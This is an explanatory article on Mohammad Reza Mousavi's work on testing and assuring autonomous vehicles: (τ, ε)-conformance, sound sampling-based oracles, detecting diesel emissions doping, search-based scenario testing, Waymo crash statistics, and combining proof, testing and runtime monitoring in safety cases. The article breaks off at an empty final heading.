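# Mohammad Reza Mousavi on testing and assuring autonomous vehicles that use machine learning

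## Checking a vehicle against its specification, 2014 to 2020

Mohammad Reza Mousavi is a computer scientist who studies how to test software that controls physical machines, especially partly or fully self-driving vehicles. He received his doctorate from Eindhoven University of Technology in 2005, worked at universities in Iceland, the Netherlands and Sweden, and then held a chair at the University of Leicester. He moved to King's College London in 2021 and is Professor of Software Engineering there, according to the King's College London page *Mohammad Reza Mousavi*. He also led the Verifiability Node of the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems research programme. His main field is model-based testing, in which engineers write a model of how a system should behave, derive tests from it and run them on the real system. Mousavi's own web page, *Mohammad Reza Mousavi*, mentions industrial projects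 of this kind on automotive and healthcare systems.

Adaptive cruise control, one example of what he tests, holds a speed the driver has chosen and brakes to keep a gap when a slower car appears ahead. It is a cyber-physical system, in which software controls physical equipment (here a radar or camera, an engine and brakes). Its specification is a precise statement or model of what it should do. This might be a single rule, such as "stay at least two seconds behind the car ahead". A fuller specification is a mathematical model that calculates the right acceleration at every moment from the movement of the car ahead. The record of such a quantity over time is a trajectory. In conformance testing, a tester gives the model and the real car the same traffic and checks whether the two resulting trajectories are close enough. The rule or program that decides this is the test oracle.

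A modern cruise control may include a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules. The usual example is image recognition that picks out the car ahead, which is hard to write a specification for. Most of Mousavi's work between 2014 and 2020 starts from the easier situation in which somebody has a model of correct behaviour. Even then, the oracle is difficult to get right, and mistakes in it are serious. Test results feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use such as motorway driving. An oracle that passes faulty cars undermines that argument, while one that fails good cars sends engineers looking for faults that don't exist.

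### Close enough in time and in value

Every real car would fail an oracle that required the two trajectories to be equal. Araujo, Mousavi and Nejati (2025), in *Temporal and Spatial Fault Detection for Connected Cyber-Physical Systems*, name three ordinary causes of harmless mismatch: sensor noise, communication delays and mechanical backlash, the play between moving parts that lets a motor turn slightly before the part it drives moves. A tolerance on the value alone isn't enough, because if the acceleration is rising steeply and the car runs a fraction of a second late, the gap at any given instant can be large even though the car is behaving correctly.

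The definition that Mousavi adopted comes from other researchers. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a group led from Georgios Fainekos's laboratory at Arizona State University together with engineers at Toyota, proposed two separate tolerances: τ (tau) for time and ε (epsilon) for value. They adapted an older definition that had a single tolerance for both, which they found too restrictive because outputs and times can have very different magnitudes. In the form that Mousavi and his co-authors use, two trajectories y₁ and y₂ are (τ, ε)-close when both of these conditions hold:

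- for every moment t in y₁ there is a moment s in y₂ such that |t − s| ≤ τ and ‖y₁(t) − y₂(s)‖ ≤ ε;
- for every moment t in y₂ there is a moment s in y₁ such that |t − s| ≤ τ and ‖y₂(t) − y₁(s)‖ ≤ ε.

A system conforms to its specification if the two outputs are (τ, ε)-close for every possible input.

Suppose a cruise control is tested with τ = 1 s and ε = 0.5 m/s². In the model, the acceleration climbs from zero at a steady 1 m/s² per second for two seconds and then levels off at 2 m/s². The real car does the same, but 0.8 s later. While both are climbing, the two accelerations differ by 0.8 m/s² at each instant, so an oracle with only the value tolerance would fail the car. Under (τ, ε)-closeness it passes, because every value in the model's trajectory appears in the car's 0.8 s later, within the allowed second. The recording has to continue past the end of the climb, or the last values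 would have nothing to match. The tolerances also add up. On this ramp a delay of 1.5 s would still pass, because τ covers one second of it and the remaining half second produces a gap of 0.5 m/s², which ε just covers. An engineer who picks τ and ε separately may therefore allow more deviation than intended.

Now suppose that the acceleration should stay at zero but the car gives a brief jolt of 2 m/s². Every moment of the model's flat trajectory has a match in the car's, since the car's acceleration is also zero just before and after the jolt. The jolt has no match, because the model's trajectory never comes within 0.5 m/s² of it, so the car fails. The definition requires matches in both directions because checking only the model's moments would miss the jolt, and checking only the car's would miss a short burst of braking that is in the model but that the car skips.

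Even with both directions, the relation ignores the order of events inside the time window, as Dimitrova, Gazda, Mousavi and colleagues point out in *Conformance-Based Doping Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020). A car that accelerates and then brakes can pass against a model that brakes and then accelerates, if it all happens within a second. That difference matters for a car close behind a lorry. A stricter relation, Skorokhod conformance, fixes this by allowing only time shifts that keep events in order.

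Mousavi settled on the Abbas definition after comparing it with its rivals. In *Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mohaqeqi, Mousavi and Taha (2014) compared two existing theories and proved under which assumptions they coincide. A year later, Khakpour and Mousavi extended the comparison to three in *Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Abbas and colleagues observed that one rival, which Michiel van Osch had developed at Eindhoven, amounts to the Abbas definition with both tolerances set to zero. It was never widely adopted in practice, which Dimitrova and colleagues attribute partly to its poor handling of approximation.

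Abbas and colleagues give three reasons for comparing a car with a model instead of checking it directly against the requirements that the model already meets. Too little may be known about the workings of a bought-in component to check it formally, some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans, and much of what a complex system does appears in no requirement. If the car stays close to the model throughout, it will probably also share the model's good behaviour that no requirement describes. The argument is sensible, but it makes confidence in the car depend on confidence in the model, and the comparison will not catch a mistake that the car shares with the model.

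Testers cannot try every input, so Abbas and colleagues used an optimisation tool, S-TaLiRo, to search for one that makes the two outputs diverge. If the tool finds such an input, the system does not conform, and the engineer has a concrete case to debug. If it finds none, that is evidence that the system conforms, but not proof.

### What sampling does to a verdict

The definition concerns continuous signals, but a computer records only samples of them, perhaps one every few hundredths of a second. Mousavi's own contribution to this line of work began in 2016 with *Sound Test-Suites for Cyber-Physical Systems*, in which he and Mohaqeqi examined whether the natural way of applying the definition to samples gives correct verdicts. This procedure compares each sample of the system's output with all the specification's samples within τ of it, and fails the system if none of them lies within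 ε. They proved that the resulting set of tests is not sound, meaning that it can fail a system that does conform.

Their example is a thermostat. In the model, the temperature peaks at 18 degrees after 2 seconds. The system under test follows the same curve 0.2 seconds later and 4 degrees higher. The tolerances are 1 second and 4 degrees, so the system conforms. The system peaks at 22 degrees, and the only point on the model's curve within 4 degrees of that is its peak at 2 seconds. But the samples are 0.03 seconds apart, and 0.2 is not a whole multiple of 0.03. If one sample falls on the system's peak at 2.2 seconds, none can fall on the model's peak at 2 seconds. The correct thermostat then fails the test because the matching point was not sampled.

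Sampling faster doesn't remove the problem. For any specification whose output has an ordinary peak or trough (in their words, "all thinkable practical cases") and for any sampling period, one can construct a conforming system that fails the test. As in the thermostat example, the construction shifts the model's own output by exactly ε in value and by a suitably chosen fraction of the sampling period in time. Such a system is right at the edge of the tolerances, and one comfortably inside them would be in no danger of failing, so the theorem does not show that false alarms are common.

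The remedy is for the oracle to compare values with a tolerance of ε + Δp instead of ε, where p is the time between samples and Δp is the most the specification's output can change within any interval of length p. No conforming system can then fail, because each of its samples matches some point on the specification's continuous curve to within ε. A recorded sample of the specification lies at most one period from that point, so its value differs from the point's by at most Δp and from the system's sample by at most ε + Δp.

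For the cruise control above, with its ramp of 1 m/s² per second, sampling every 0.1 s gives a Δp of 0.1 m/s² and a working threshold of 0.6. Halving the sampling period halves the margin, but only while the output changes smoothly. If the model's acceleration jumps by 3 m/s² when the controller changes mode, Δp is at least 3 however fast the sampling, and the test becomes nearly useless around the jump.

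The margin can cause tests to miss faults, because a real deviation slightly larger than ε can now fall within it. *A Process for Sound Conformance Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) gives engineers a procedure for handling this trade-off. They choose a sampling rate that the hardware can sustain, choose τ and ε from knowledge of the system, and compute the margin. If the total threshold is too loose to be useful, they choose a faster sampling rate or tighter tolerances before running any tests.

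Computing Δp requires a bound on everything the model can do between samples. In *Sound Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues used an existing toolbox, CORA, to compute this bound by reachability analysis, which encloses all the values a system could reach in a given stretch of time. The enclosures are somewhat too large, so the margin is overestimated. This can cause the test to miss faults, but it cannot bring back false alarms.

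They tried the method on a controller for the air-fuel ratio of a car engine. The controller has four modes (start-up, normal running, high power and sensor failure) and outputs the amount of fuel to inject. The system under test was the model itself with its output delayed by 0.5 s and sampled every 0.03 s. With τ set to 0.5 s and ε to zero, it should have passed, but it failed at a few points, for instance where the model gave 15.68 and the nearest sample of the delayed copy gave 15.55. The test passed once they added a margin of 0.153, which came from the reachability analysis. The margin is only 1 to 1.6 per cent of the fuel values the paper lists, and computing it took 8.4 seconds.

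The case study shows clearly that the correction works on a realistic controller model. But the "implementation" was a shifted copy, not code running in an engine, and the researchers planted no fault in it. The study therefore doesn't measure how many real faults the wider threshold would miss.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions. Someone must have written the specification as a hybrid automaton, a model made of operating modes, each with its own differential equations, and conditions for switching between them. The system under test must in principle be describable in the same terms, though nobody has to write that description. Samples must come at regular intervals. The same input must always produce the same output. This last assumption fails for cars that exchange messages over an unreliable network, and Mousavi's later work drops it. The car can contain a learned component,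 since the test treats it as a black box, but the method still needs a model of correct behaviour to compare the car with.

A pass proves much less than a fail. The sampled procedure checks only from the system's side, so it can miss the skipped burst of braking described earlier, even though the definition would catch it. Araujo and colleagues acknowledged this. They conjectured, but did not prove, that a second check with tighter tolerances (τ − p/2 in time, and ε reduced by the change possible in half a period) would catch every non-conforming system. That check would also require a bound on how fast the real system's output can change, so the system could no longer be treated as a black box.

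### Comparing a car with itself

Outsiders who suspect a manufacturer of cheating usually have no model of its engines, although the manufacturer does. This became a practical problem in the diesel emissions scandal of 2015, when millions of diesel cars turned out to carry "defeat devices", which weakened the exhaust cleaning in everyday use but kept emissions low during the official laboratory test. Researchers call this kind of tampering software doping, which means intentionally changing a system's normal behaviour against the interests of its user or of society.

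Dimitrova and colleagues used conformance to detect it without any model of the engine. Their method compares the car's behaviour on the official test cycle, a fixed profile of speed against time, with its behaviour on a slightly altered cycle. A car is "clean" if similar inputs always lead to similar outputs. Instead of a full specification, the comparison needs a reference run and a contract. In the reference run, the car drives the official cycle, and its emissions become the standard for the other runs. The contract is an agreed statement of how to measure differences between inputs and between outputs, and how large each may be.

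Earlier theories of doping had the same structure but compared speeds instant by instant, which works badly with a human driver. A driver who brakes two seconds late produces a large momentary gap in speed, so the altered run no longer counts as similar to the official one and the car passes by default, regardless of its emissions. Allowing a shift in time keeps such runs in the comparison. The tolerance of (τ, ε)-closeness usually applies to a test's outputs, where it prevents false alarms, but here it applies to the inputs and prevents missed faults.

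The researchers tested a Nissan NV200 Evalia, a diesel van, on rollers in a laboratory. It emitted 180 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the official European cycle and 204 on a version with four sharper accelerations, an unremarkable increase. On a version that added a gentle wave of up to 5 km/h to the speed, it emitted 584. That was 404 mg/km more than on the official cycle, far above the permitted excess of 180. The result is striking, but the run only narrowly counted. The inexperienced driver had strayed from the official cycle by as much as 16.2 km/h, and the limit was 15 km/h. The run qualified only with a time tolerance of one second, which the official regulations allow and which reduced the largest gap to 14.2 km/h.

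A larger group including Mousavi repeated the work in November 2020 with proper control of temperature and engine preparation. *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* (Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2022) reports two runs of each of three altered cycles. One changes the order of some town-driving phases, one repeats the official cycle immediately with a warm engine, and the third is the wavy cycle. The average on the official cycle was 182 mg/km. The speed gaps in the table are those that remain after undoing the planned reordering or repetition.

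| Run | Nitrogen oxides (mg/km) | Excess over 182 | Speed gap, no time tolerance (km/h) | Speed gap, 3 s tolerance (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, 1 | 392 | 210 | 16 | 11 |
| Reordered, 2 | 316 | 134 | 11 | 7 |
| Repeated, 1 (second half) | 382 | 200 | 15 | 9 |
| Repeated, 2 (second half) | 408 | 226 | 25 | 8 |
| Wavy, 1 | 483 | 301 | 18 | 12 |
| Wavy, 2 | 632 | 450 | 13 | 9 |

With limits of 15 km/h on the input and 180 mg/km on the output, and a time tolerance of three seconds in the contract, five of the six runs show doping. With no time tolerance, the comparison would have excluded three of those five.

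The repeated cycle provides the strongest evidence. Exhaust cleaning generally works better in a hot engine, so the second half should have been cleaner than the first, but in both runs it was much dirtier. Biewer and colleagues see no physical explanation and note that software could easily time the 1,180 seconds of the official cycle. The wavy cycle is weaker evidence because constant speeding up and slowing down can itself raise emissions, though they consider a factor of 2.7 or 3.5 too large to explain this way. All the results come from one van, and they warn that its cleaning system sometimes regenerates itself at moments an outsider cannot predict, which limits how far any two runs can be compared.

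The test result also depends heavily on who writes the contract. Biewer and colleagues describe theirs as very generous to manufacturers. This is true of its output limit, which lets emissions nearly double. But a looser input limit makes the test harder to pass, because it brings more runs into the comparison and gives the car more chances to fail.

Passing the test also shows only that a vehicle is consistent. The van emitted 182 mg/km on the official cycle, more than twice the legal limit of 80 and three times the 60.8 in its own certificate. The test compares the vehicle with itself and uses that 182 as the standard, so a van that emitted 182 mg/km on every cycle would have passed.

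## Learned driving functions and the endless list of scenarios, 2020 to 2024

Every test described so far compared the vehicle's behaviour with either a model of correct behaviour or the vehicle's own run on an official cycle. Testers usually have neither for a car that drives itself through a town. In *Exploring Trust & Driverless Cars*, a December 2020 podcast interview with Sean Riley, Mousavi described how he would test such a car.

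Mousavi began with how engineers used to build a safety case. They listed the scenarios they considered typical uses and misuses of a function. Each scenario described a traffic situation, including the road, other road users and events. For adaptive cruise control, the list might contain a slower car ahead, a car cutting in and a driver who has fallen asleep. Mousavi said that listing the scenarios for an autonomous car is "simply impossible", because the car will meet an infinite number of them and some are completely unknown at the start.

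The second reason is more serious because testers cannot sample from a kind of situation that nobody has thought of. An approaching car can have infinitely many speeds, but a tester can try a few dozen and reasonably assume that the speeds in between give similar results.

Mousavi proposes automating the search instead. Engineers define measures of how challenging or interesting a scenario is for the function under test. A program, which may itself use AI, looks for the classes of scenario that score highest. Testing and verification then concentrate on those classes, and "proof of coverage of all those cases" becomes an automatically generated safety case. He thought the techniques were nearly ready for industrial tools, but said very little of the research had reached industry yet.

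Any such program needs a rule for recognising a failure when it finds one. For learned components, that rule is often missing.

### A detector with a score but no requirement

In *Trustworthiness by design*, Moreau and Mousavi (2024) call writing requirements for AI "more a craft than a science". They write that developers often specify machine-learning applications by optimisation and efficiency measures, but should start from requirements tied to the needs of the people affected. The piece summarises an article in *Communications of the ACM*, and its wording closely follows *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022), which Moreau and Mousavi wrote with thirteen other researchers from the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme.

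Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 20 camera frames a second and misses the pedestrian in 100 of 10,000 test frames. If those are single frames scattered over 100 different people, the detector misses each person for a twentieth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 0.7 metres. If they are 100 consecutive frames of one person pushing a bicycle after dark, it misses that person for five seconds, and the car travels about 70 metres. The score is 99 per cent in both cases, so training that rewards only the score does not favour scattered misses over consecutive ones.

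The score also doesn't measure the opposite mistake, detecting a pedestrian who isn't there. A developer can make the detector find more pedestrians by letting it react to fainter evidence, but then the car will brake more often for shadows. Riley complained in the interview that his own car had braked hard for a vehicle that was leaving by a filter lane. An accuracy figure doesn't show how many needless stops are acceptable to avoid missing one person, so somebody has to decide.

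*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a better requirement, that the perception system should correctly classify another road user within one second of that road user becoming visible to the laser scanner. The detector with scattered misses would pass and the one with the five-second gap would fail. The one-second limit still needs a justification, since a car travels 14 metres in that time at 50 km/h and 31 metres at 110 km/h, but it is specific enough for engineers to debate and for a program to check.

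Rules for the whole car are hard to write for a different reason. Traffic law already exists, but it was written for people. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the UK Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to pull in again "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Driving instructors spend much of their time teaching what such phrases mean in particular cases. Developers sometimes avoid the problem by requiring only that the system match observed human driving, but the requirement then includes whatever those drivers did badly.

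A requirement that looks complete can leave out an assumption that seems too obvious to mention. In another of their examples, engineers use a program to generate a controller for a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. The program reports that no such controller exists, because the engineers didn't specify that walls don't move.

### How a search finds hard cases

Before the interview, Mousavi had worked on automated search on systems simple enough to have a full model. *Multi-objective search for effective testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Araujo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2019), which he co-wrote, describes a tool called HyConf that pursues three objectives together.

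The first is closeness to violation. The tool fixes the time tolerance τ from (τ, ε)-conformance and calculates the critical epsilon, the smallest ε at which the system's output would still count as close to its ideal target. For a cruise control, the target could be the gap the driver has chosen and the output the actual gap. The tool searches for inputs that make the critical epsilon as large as possible, because a large value means that the input has pushed the output far from the target.

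The second objective, coverage, is to visit every operating mode in the system's model, since a fault may be present in only one of them. The third, diversity, is to generate inputs that differ from earlier ones. The tool measures this difference around the moments when an earlier input changed abruptly, because otherwise two constant signals at different levels would count as diverse.

HyConf builds each input one time step at a time, choosing each value with one of two standard optimisation methods. Simulated annealing tries random changes and accepts bad ones less readily as it proceeds, while a genetic algorithm produces new candidates from the best so far. For each mode, the tool first steers the system there and then tries to maximise the critical epsilon. Once it has one input per mode, it generates more, now also optimising for diversity, until it reaches a limit the user sets.

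Because the tool chooses values step by step, it may discard one that looks unpromising now but could cause a failure ten steps later. Having several different inputs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The tool can also generate inputs that would never occur, such as a wind that rises from 0 to 100 metres per second in a hundredth of a second. To prevent this, the researchers suggest that developers add limits to the model.

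They tested HyConf on two four-mode models, one of a boost converter (a circuit that raises a voltage) and one of a car's pneumatic suspension. They planted 82 faults in the converter model and 105 in the suspension model, and compared HyConf with random inputs and with S-TaLiRo, the Arizona group's search tool. The table gives the number of faults found. All rows except the last use the genetic algorithm.

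| Method | Boost converter (82 faults) | Suspension (105 faults) |
|---|---|---|
| HyConf, all three objectives | 71 | 94 |
| HyConf without diversity | 64 | 85 |
| HyConf without coverage | 59 | 70 |
| S-TaLiRo | 62 | 80 |
| Random inputs | 43 | 61 |

Search clearly found more faults than random testing, even though the random method ran for as long as the slowest of the others. Without coverage, HyConf found fewer faults than S-TaLiRo on both systems. Yet coverage is also the hardest objective to carry over to a self-driving car. The suspension's four modes come from its model. A city street has no such model, so engineers have to invent the classes that the search will cover.

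As Araujo and colleagues acknowledge, two small examples with planted faults don't represent cyber-physical systems in general, and the result depends on the chosen tolerances. Neither system was self-driving or contained a learned component. Tuncali and colleagues, who worked without Mousavi, applied search to simulated cars with neural networks in the loop. They varied the scenario, such as the paths of other road users, and looked for cases in which the whole car broke a requirement. They tested the whole car because a planner and a controller can sometimes compensate for a detector's mistake. Search therefore works on learned driving functions, but only within the variations that somebody has chosen to include.

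### What coverage leaves unknown

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. They include Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, who come from the older field of software reliability. They criticize scenario-based testing in general, but their criticism applies directly to the plan Mousavi described.

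They start from the probability that a car fails in a scenario drawn at random from real driving. If testers divide all scenarios into classes, this probability is

θ = θ₁·Op₁ + θ₂·Op₂ + … + θₙ·Opₙ

where Opᵢ is the share of real driving that falls in class i, and θᵢ is the chance of failure within that class. A coverage figure contains neither number. Testers can visit every class on their list and still have no estimate of θ, which is the residual risk that a safety case is supposed to bound. They also have no principled point at which to stop, because the stopping point should depend on how much residual risk is acceptable. For a class that nobody has thought of, both numbers are missing and the coverage report won't show the gap.

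Finding failures doesn't show how often they would happen in real traffic either. If a search turns up 30 crashes in 100 simulated scenarios, that doesn't mean the car crashes in 30 per cent of such situations, because the search was designed to find crashes. Statisticians can correct for this when they know how the sampling differs from real traffic. That difference is hard to work out for a search like HyConf's, where each choice depends on the last.

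The group also questions whether searching for hard cases is the best way to make a car safer. A 1980 IBM study found that over 60 per cent of the faults in some large systems were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A tester could remove many such faults without reducing the risk much.

To illustrate their comparison of the two approaches with round numbers, suppose a fault affects one class of scenario out of 100 and makes the car fail in a tenth of the scenarios in that class. A tester with 1,000 tests gives each class ten, and has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing the fault. A second tester draws 1,000 scenarios at random from real traffic. If the class accounts for one in 10,000 real situations, the second tester will miss the fault 99 per cent of the time, so testing by class is much better. If the class accounts for one situation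 in five, the second tester is almost certain to find the fault, but the first still has a 35 per cent chance of missing it and releasing a car that fails in one situation out of fifty.

The model is deliberately simple, with one fault and a repair that always works. Zhao and colleagues conclude only that neither approach is always better. A good search would also improve the first tester's odds by finding the fault more often within its class. That supports Mousavi's case for using search to find faults, but not the claim that coverage amounts to a safety case.

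Most of this testing happens in simulation, which adds another source of error. The group proposes checking a simulator by comparing its failure rate with that of a sample from the road. In their invented example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near-misses (3.4 per cent) and 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25 per cent). They require 95 per cent confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but here the confidence is only 83 per cent. An improved simulator, with 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios, just passes. Two percentage points is a generous allowance on a rate of 3.4 per cent. They also warn that a small road sample will usually contain no crashes, so a simulator that misses the same rare dangers as the sample could pass.

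Simulation can be used to estimate a crash rate by imitating ordinary traffic instead of searching for dangerous scenarios. *TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated episodes with Autoware, an open-source driving system, and a rate of 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave Autoware the exact position of everything around it, so the experiment left out the errors of learned perception.

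The traditional way to show that a car is safe is to drive it on real roads. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) sets out the formula in the international standard ISO 21448 for how far the car must drive. It must cover a distance of −ln(α)/A without a hazardous event, where A is the acceptable rate of such events and α is the accepted chance of passing a car that exceeds that rate. With α at 5 per cent, this is about three times the average distance between events at the acceptable rate. If one event per 100 million miles is acceptable, the car must drive about 300 million miles without any. The formula also assumes that the route exposes the car to enough of the known and unknown hazards, so road testing has a coverage problem too.

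### Crash records from driverless services

Riley asked Mousavi whether autonomous cars have fewer crashes than ordinary ones. Mousavi replied that putting cars on the road to collect the statistics would be "not responsible". He preferred a safety case that is exhaustive "in some sense", for example one that covers recorded accident scenarios.

The statistics have since become available, mostly from Waymo, the Google offshoot that runs driverless taxis in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo staff, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle crashes with a reported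 injury also fell significantly.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study, followed as a preprint in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they counted 64 crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers. If the 64 crashes are independent random events, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 60 to 76 per cent.

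That interval accounts only for chance. The researchers also had to judge from the crash reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept 22 per cent of 736 reports from all companies. People leave about half of all crashes unreported, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. The results also varied by city. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

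This is strong evidence that one company's cars, in the places where they drove, crashed much less often than human drivers do. It answers Riley's question, which scenario coverage could not. But Mousavi's objection was about the order of events, and it still applies. None of these figures existed when Waymo sent out its first empty cars, and if the cars had been worse than human drivers, members of the public would have been hit before this became known.

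The records also show a weakness in his preferred alternative. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 per cent less often, so driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. A catalogue of past accidents mostly records the mistakes of tired, drunk or distracted people, and a car that passes every case in it may still fail in a way that no person would.

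Road records help least with new software. Mousavi pointed out in the interview that cars receive updates while they are in service, and that how to assure their safety through continual change was an open research question. A crash rate over 50 million miles is an average over every software version that drove those miles. The usual statistics assume a constant failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues list software updates among the reasons this assumption fails. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a model in which the rate changes as developers update the system. Older miles can then count towards a newer version, but only if the past trend continues. Zhao and colleagues warn that models of this type can be badly wrong even for a system where they worked well before.

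The alternative is to start counting again with each release. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million miles to June 2026, a 95 per cent reduction, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58. At that human rate, the ISO formula requires a new release to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show with 95 per cent confidence that it beats the benchmark. Waymo's fleet now drives that far in about a month, but a company with a few dozen cars would need years. Both companies would be testing the release on passengers and pedestrians, so the evidence that justifies releasing it has to be gathered beforehand.

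## Combining proof, testing and other evidence in a safety case, 2020 to 2026

In November 2020, a month before the interview with Riley, Mousavi and researchers from several British universities started the Verifiability Node, a project on how to gather that evidence. It was part of the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022) set out the project's approach, and the magazine *Computer* published the article in February 2023.

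Its eleven authors argue that a single modelling language, tool or technique for a whole autonomous system is not "feasible or desirable", because the parts are too different, and that developers should instead use several methods that corroborate one another. Engineers describe a car's brakes with differential equations, its decision rules with logic, and its learned detector with error rates measured on images, and a method that suits one of these is usually little use for the others. Two of the eleven, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, had helped to make part of this case earlier in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2018), which judged that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that such systems are correct.

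The Node wanted to verify both reliability and "beneficiality". A reliable system does its task correctly and consistently. A beneficial one makes decisions that serve people, so beneficiality concerns why a system acts as well as what it does. The article uses the killer robot in *The Terminator* to show that reliability is undesirable in a harmful system. Its real-world example, which cites diesel research that Mousavi co-wrote, is a system that secretly pollutes more than the law allows, as an engine controller might do while otherwise working reliably.

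A system's reasons are easiest to check when they are written down. In a belief-desire-intention model, the developer specifies the system's beliefs, goals and chosen actions, so a proof can cover the goals as well as the actions. A network that turns camera images directly into steering has no such specification, so its developers have to infer its goals from its behaviour. This way of establishing beneficiality therefore mainly suits cars that keep their high-level decisions in readable rules.

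### One crossing, three kinds of evidence

The following example illustrates how the methods could fit together. Its numbers are made up, and it is not one of the Node's case studies. A driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 50 km/h. A learned detector looks for people, hand-written rules determine when to brake, and a monitor checks both while the car is moving. The developer wants to claim that the car will stop if somebody is on the crossing when the car is 25 metres away.

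Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof or exhaustive checking to show that a model has a stated property, suits the decision rules. A program called a model checker goes through every state the rules can reach and confirms that the car always stops in time if the detector reports a person at 25 metres or more. The car travels 7 metres in the half-second before the brakes act, and another 16 metres if they slow it at 6 m/s², which leaves two metres to spare. This result covers every case in the model, including combinations no tester would think to try. But it starts from the detector's report, so it doesn't cover a person the detector misses. It also assumes a dry road. If the road were wet and the brakes slowed the car at only 4 m/s², the car would reach the crossing at about 25 km/h.

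Nobody can write a complete rule for what a person looks like, so testers have to test the detector. If they run 3,000 simulated approaches, drawn at random from a model of ordinary traffic, and the detector reports the person in time in all of them, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one such approach in 1,000. For a car that meets people at 20 crossings a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean a failure about every 50 days. The figure applies only to simulated people in simulated light. If the simulator never produces low sun on a wet road, the tests don't show how well the detector works in those conditions.

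Runtime verification, which checks a system against stated properties while it operates, can check some of the assumptions behind the other two methods. The monitor compares the car's actual braking with the 6 m/s² used in the proof. If the car achieves only 4 m/s², the monitor limits it to 44 km/h, from which it can still stop within 25 metres. The monitor can also slow the car when the camera and radar disagree. However, it can't warn of a person whom no sensor detects, and it may discover that the road is wet only when the car is already braking for the crossing.

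Monitoring of this kind became more prominent in Mousavi's later writing. In 2024, Moreau and Mousavi argued that verification at design time "can only provide a partial solution" for systems that learn and adapt, and that developers need to combine it with runtime techniques. The need is greatest in uncontrolled surroundings, such as public roads. They also said that researchers still had to work out how best to combine the two, particularly for safety-critical systems with vague requirements.

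### A shared meaning and a store of verified parts

The three results can be combined only if "the detector reports a person" means the same thing in each. In the proof it is either true or false, but in the simulator it may be a score attached to a box in an image, and the monitor receives a stream of such scores. If the testers count a detection as soon as one frame passes a threshold, but the rules require three such frames in a row, the tests don't support the assumption used in the proof.

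The Node's remedy is a shared mathematical semantics, a set of definitions that gives models in different notations a common meaning. It builds on Unifying Theories of Programming, which treats programs and models alike as logical statements about what someone could observe before and after they run. Researchers can then translate a result from one notation to another and check that the translation hasn't changed it. They have encoded the definitions in Isabelle/UTP, software that checks proofs step by step. This would expose the mismatch over frames but would not make the simulator more realistic.

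The researchers hoped this foundation would make possible a "verified autonomy store", roughly an app store for parts of autonomous systems. A supplier would submit a component, such as a pedestrian detector, and the store would check it extensively. Buyers would get the software with its design models, a description of the platforms and environments it suits, its stated properties and the evidence for them. The store would check each update automatically and add new evidence, such as test results from systems already in use. It would also check how components behave together, since two parts that are safe separately may not be safe in the same car. Mousavi and colleagues expected reuse to reduce the cost of verification, which developers now largely repeat for each system.

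The store was a long-term vision. By the time of the article, the researchers had designed a first generation of languages for stating properties and operating requirements, and had expressed part of the shared semantics in Isabelle/UTP. They had also combined several models of a robot that helps people dress, built a general framework for runtime monitoring, and used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, to make verification more efficient.

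Their shared case studies were the dressing robot and a firefighting drone. Neither involved a car in traffic, although some of the work did concern cars, including the monitoring algorithm from the diesel study and a separate paper by Gleifer Alves, Dennis and Fisher on verifying rules for road junctions. A dressing robot works slowly with one person who knows it is there, so success with it would be weak evidence that the same combination of methods works for a car at a crossing.

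### When the evidence shares a weakness

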